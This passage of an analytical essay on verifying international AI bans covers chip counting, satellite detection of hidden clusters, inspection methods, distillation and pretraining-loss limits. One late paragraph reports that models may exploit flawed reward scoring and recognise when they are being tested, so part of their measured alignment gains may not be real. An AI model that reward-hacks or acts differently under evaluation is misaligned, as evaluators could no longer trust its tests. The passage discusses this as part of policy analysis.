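A government that puts the risk at 25 percent would keep to a ban without the threat of a penalty, but would abandon it if it came to believe that its rival was cheating. Fear of the risk therefore makes a treaty self-enforcing only if the parties can check on each other. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent would cheat even if it trusted its partner to comply.

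The last column assumes that a second competitor doesn't make catastrophe more likely. If racing raised the risk by more than about seven percentage points, each of these governments would do better to stay out, even if its rival went ahead.

The case for a self-enforcing ban therefore depends on what leaders believe, and informed people disagree widely. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, and that Amodei has put the risk of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. They also report that 38 percent of surveyed AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means most gave a lower figure. The website says that a state which saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of death might gamble, but calls those odds badly wrong. That may be right, but a treaty has to work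 given what governments actually believe, and a government that disagreed about the odds would be the most likely to break it.

Governments have shown little sign of such fear. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a 2024 report in which a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. The American public is more cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

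### Enforcement inside China and the United States

Sceptics in Washington often doubt that China would enforce a ban at home. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan in September 2025 to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But he announced it while such work was legal, so it is weak evidence of what Alibaba would do if Beijing forbade it.

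China's government has more power over its companies than most governments do, but it has had mixed success in suppressing dispersed activities. It banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's recorded share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero that summer, then returned to about a fifth within months. Like small AI clusters, mining computers can run in any warehouse with enough electricity. Illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China also continued for years before the authorities suppressed it.

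A frontier training run would be harder to overlook than a foam factory because it needs thousands of closely connected chips. Beijing could probably stop Alibaba from carrying one out, but it would have more trouble finding every cluster of 17 H100s, especially those with smuggled chips. Other governments could not easily tell whether Beijing had failed to find a cluster or had chosen not to look.

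China would have similar doubts about the United States. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. The American government might have to compensate owners if it took their chips, and a ban on publishing AI research could fail in court. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban was constitutional.

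## Where the comparisons fail for computing power

Washington and Beijing would have less need to trust each other if outsiders could count AI chips and see what they were being used for. British officers could look into a ship's hold, nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and a few remote stations can measure the world's CFC-11. Chips are in some respects easier to count than any of these, but an inspector learns much less from the count about whether anyone has broken a rule. A hidden cluster can also now do more than most treaty drafters assumed.

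### Monitored chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide policing a compute limit into three tasks: keeping chips in monitored data centres from doing banned work, tracking every new chip from the factory into a monitored data centre, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They are fairly confident about the monitored chips, because inspectors who can't work out what a data centre is doing can have the operator cut power to the whole building. This assumes that the host government cooperates. They also think governments could track new chips from the few factories that make them, though the smuggling of chips into China shows how poor tracking is today.

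Hidden chips are the hardest of the three. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming an owner. About 3.4 million more belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

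A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch's survey of large data centres, which drew on permits, company documents and satellite images, had located only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. Nuclear inspectors in Iran had verified 98 percent of the most highly enriched uranium before the bombing in 2025, but they had access to the sites, whereas Epoch used public information and looked only for the largest facilities.

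Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusual for a building of that size. Smaller facilities use much the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings, and one with 100 H100-equivalents is indistinguishable from them from the outside.

The number of places to check also rises steeply as inspections extend to smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. An inspectorate could probably visit them all, since the IAEA already inspects more than 1,400 nuclear facilities a year. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, the demand of about 100 H100s. Millions of other American businesses use about that much electricity.

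The 10-megawatt cut-off depends on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest facility that a search could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide a facility. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

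The analysis covers only specialised AI chips and only technical obstacles. It leaves out commercial secrecy, sovereignty, and how the United States and China would check each other's policing. These could easily matter more than satellite resolution. For example, the IAEA knows how to measure uranium, but Iran did not let its inspectors in for most of 2026.

### What a hidden cluster could train

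Whether small facilities matter depends on how long they would take to break the rule. In a real training run, perhaps 40 percent of an H100's peak speed is useful, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The time a cluster needs to reach a compute threshold is then

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

For 1,000 chips and a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. For 10,000 chips and 10²⁷ FLOP, it gives 250 million seconds, or about eight years.

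| H100s in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

If satellites could find every cluster of 10,000 chips or more, and nothing smaller, the largest cluster they missed would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and its chips would be obsolete long before then. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and governments could enforce such a ban against undeclared sites largely by satellite.

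A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is a borderline case, because searchers would have more than nine months to receive a tip-off or notice something odd. At 10²⁵ they would have a month. At 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, even 1,000 chips would reach it in a month, and satellites would help little. A limit that low works only if governments have tracked nearly every chip, which is why the draft requires members to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

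These times are probably overestimates. The MIRI draft assumes a less precise number format, in which each chip works about two and a half times as fast. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a 10-megawatt building can now hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each may be able to carry out one large training run together. It therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on a search for secret data centres.

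Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. At the rate of improvement MIRI assumes, an ability moves one column left in the table about every two years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips that would need nine and a half months to train a model today would need one month to train the same model in late 2028.

Anthropic's figures suggest that this has already gone further than outsiders thought. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in some cases much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected AI to speed up the search for more, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the easiest kind to enforce,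 would have allowed all of these models.

Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this because the other companies keep their figures secret.

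*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more compute. He guesses that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since would cut this to about 10²⁶. If he is right, a secret project would need 10,000 H100s for most of a year to match the model that Anthropic released in June. That would still be a large project, but satellites might miss it.

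### Checking a declared data centre

Most of the world's large clusters would presumably be declared, since their owners advertise them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors at such a site would have to establish that the chips did the declared work and nothing else.

The inspectors would start by counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether anyone moved them. The operator would log each job, including the program, the data and the number of chips. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. One of those seven, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, also includes cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and inspections at short notice.

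To test whether the log is true, a verifier can rerun parts of it. During training, a developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the earlier copy, repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the later one. A sample is enough to catch most lies. If 2 percent of the intervals are false, the chance that 150 random checks hit at least one of them is

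1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The check is harder in practice because the same program can give slightly different results on different runs, so the verifier has to distinguish this normal variation from signs of a false record. A developer could also design code or data to pass the check, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this. The rerun would also need a separate cluster that both countries trusted not to leak the model.

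Testing whether the log is complete works like the accounts at a nuclear plant:

unexplained computing = what the chips could have done − verified work − verified idle time

Power meters and other sensors would help show how hard the chips had worked. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ useful FLOP in a month. If inspectors can't account for 1 percent of that, the gap is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the MIRI draft's whole limit. Inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants. The accounting could be much rougher under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the site would need more than nine months to reach that limit even if every entry in the log were false.

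Network traffic can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly send each other updates to the model, while a chip answering users' questions exchanges much less data with the others. Inspectors could install network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, and compare the copied traffic with the log. Both sides would first have to be satisfied that the taps worked properly and were not being used for spying.

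A cruder method would need no taps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the updates for a big training run. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The method would be less useful against reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work resembles ordinary use.

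If the agreement requires safety tests, inspectors also have to know that the model they test is the one the company uses. Some Nvidia chips have a secure mode that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. But this mode may not withstand an attack by a government. Tests of dangerous abilities are also immature.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these tools into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, in its full form, should be able to verify compliance on its own. If each caught half of all violations, independently of the others, the six together would miss fewer than 2 percent. But the layers would not be wholly independent, because a government could remove several in one day by expelling the inspectors,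 as Iran did.

The layers that depend on people are the closest to being ready. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. According to the paper, cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. So an agreement signed soon would need more intrusive inspections than one signed in ten years, and governments would have to accept those inspections before seeing the system work.

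Inspections could expose trade secrets and give whoever runs them a great deal of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring tool that can also shut chips down.

### Against ships, uranium and CFCs

The historical cases differ from AI in what an inspector can learn by looking, how often a violator has to take a risk, and how much damage a late response can repair.

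| Property | Slave ships | Bomb-grade uranium | CFCs | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Seen by a patrol nearby | Measured with access to the site | Measured in the air worldwide | Large sites visible from space, but not the work inside |
| Lawful uses | Shackles and slave decks gave a slaver away | Very few | Many, but substitutes existed | The same chips do lawful and banned work |
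| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Cheap and exact |
| Amount needed for a violation | Roughly constant | Fixed by physics | Any banned production | Falls each year |
| Speed of a breach | Months per voyage | Days to weeks to make bomb components | Years of production | Days to months to train, minutes to copy |
| Effect of seizure | Freed the captives on board | Removes the material | Ends production, but foam keeps leaking | Stops the computing, but leaves any copies |

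Data centres are demanding to inspect because AI chips also have lawful uses. British officers searching for slave ships could infer a captain's intent from shackles in an empty hold, once the treaties let them act on that evidence. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is alarming wherever inspectors find it. An AI chip looks the same whether it is running a chatbot or training a banned model, so inspectors have to check what it is computing, which is also what companies most want to keep secret.

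Computing leaves no trace as informative as the CFC-11 in the air. A training run uses electricity and releases heat, but neither shows what the chips computed. The nearest equivalent to the atmospheric total is the number of chips the factories have made. Subtracting the declared chips from that number shows how many are still to be found, but not where they are.

Slavers and CFC makers also had to keep breaking the rules to keep making money. If patrols caught one voyage in five, a trader who sent ten ships would have an 11 percent chance of losing none (0.8¹⁰). A developer who faced the same risk and needed a single training run would have an 80 percent chance of not being caught. The developer would still need chips to use the model. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to do research, takes a large data centre, which gives enforcers a second chance to catch the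 developer. A small group that wanted the model for one cyberattack would need far fewer chips.

Enforcement after training is less effective because a model's weights can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in less than fifteen minutes. If governments seize chips after training ends, someone elsewhere may already have the weights. The closest precedent is the illegal CFC-11 in Chinese foam, which could not be recovered by closing the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that building closely, but this can't help once a developer has published the weights.

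Distillation can also spread some of a model's ability without its weights. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, a "student" model that learned from the output of a larger "teacher." It kept 97 percent of the teacher's capabilities and used 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Most policies count only the student's compute. If the same ratio held today, a student trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP could have most of the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban. DistilBERT is a small, older language model, so the ratio may be different at the frontier.

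ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. They learn through distillation, published ideas, methods that American labs have already shown to work, and possibly stolen secrets. A limit on chips does nothing to block most of these.

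This dependence also has a benefit that the slave trade did not offer. When Britain stopped trading slaves, its rivals took over the business. If American developers slowed down or held back their new models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and might slow down too. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that American restraint is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. If that is right, the first country to adopt a rule would lose less than Britain did. But the conclusion depends on guesses about what would happen if American developers slowed down, and the effect would weaken if Chinese developers caught up.

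### Where chips are easier to police

Any large shipyard could build a slave ship, and Pakistan enriched uranium despite the suppliers' restrictions, but nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to last for some years because the plants are so large and complex. Even when it changes, such a factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

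If every new chip went into a monitored data centre, the search for old ones would also get easier over time, because hidden stocks could only shrink as chips failed or became outdated. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, remains usable for far longer than any government needs. Inspectors looking for chips would therefore have to do most of their searching when an agreement began, and the longer governments wait to begin, the more chips there will be in unknown places.

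Power demand narrows the search too. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs around 100 megawatts day and night, and few buildings use that much. But high power use alone is not enough to identify a cluster. The American government has found 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Electricity records are most useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. Getting those records requires help from the local power company, which a hostile government could forbid.

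These advantages are greatest for the biggest clusters. They would have been enough if frontier models had kept needing more compute, as many people expected when governments wrote the first thresholds.

### What a limit should measure

FLOP measures how much computation goes into a model, but governments worry about what the model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws in several jurisdictions assumed that progress would come from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, much of companies' progress came from other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

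In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on how well the model predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that perplexity shows how well a model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in material it has not seen. Developers usually work with its logarithm, also known as pretraining loss:

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model as someone choosing between 2.1.

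Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he has not proposed a figure or date for the first limit.

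The measure has an advantage over FLOP because it improves when a developer finds a better pretraining algorithm, as well as when the developer buys more chips. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than compute alone for this reason. A secret algorithm that cut the compute needed for training tenfold would let a model stay below a compute threshold, but the model's loss would still reflect its capability.

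Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his other two objections, that developers could game the measure once it became a target and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

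OpenAI's own models are his best evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

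Pachocki conceded that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that this omission is large, since OpenAI's graph shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on loss would have had almost no effect on OpenAI while it developed its reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the limit might have more effect now.

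Reinforcement learning is partly a safety concern. If a developer rewards a model for high scores and the scoring has flaws, the model may learn to exploit them. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This fits Kaplan's concern that a cap would steer developers towards small models with heavier reinforcement learning. But he warns that the models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, so part of the improvement may not be real. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be subject to any limit, but the figures for OpenAI's models support Kaplan's main point whatever his motives.

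Each lab also measures loss on its own data, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI can't be compared with one at Anthropic. Pachocki thinks more openness would let researchers find a common method of comparison. He admits nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in loss might bring a large jump in ability, so regulators could easily set a limit in the wrong place.

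Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more directly than FLOP does, but are harder for a foreign government to check.

| Measure | What it misses | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better algorithms, distillation | Chip counts, power records and time |
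| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning | The model and an agreed set of unseen text |
| Capability score | Abilities that nobody tests for, or that the model hides | The finished model |
| Speed-up of AI research | Secret projects elsewhere | Internal records and staff |

Another advantage of a compute limit is that inspectors can tell from the size of a cluster, before anyone starts training, how long it would take to break the limit. Inspectors can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then somebody may have copied it. Regulators could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must let inspectors in, and base any restrictions on what the inspectors' tests find. The EU's AI Act already uses its threshold in roughly this way.

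Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors in the labs, where they could check figures for models that the public can't use. This would help with companies that agree to it. But an undeclared project would have no auditor, so other governments would still have to find it through its chips, its electricity use or someone who worked there.
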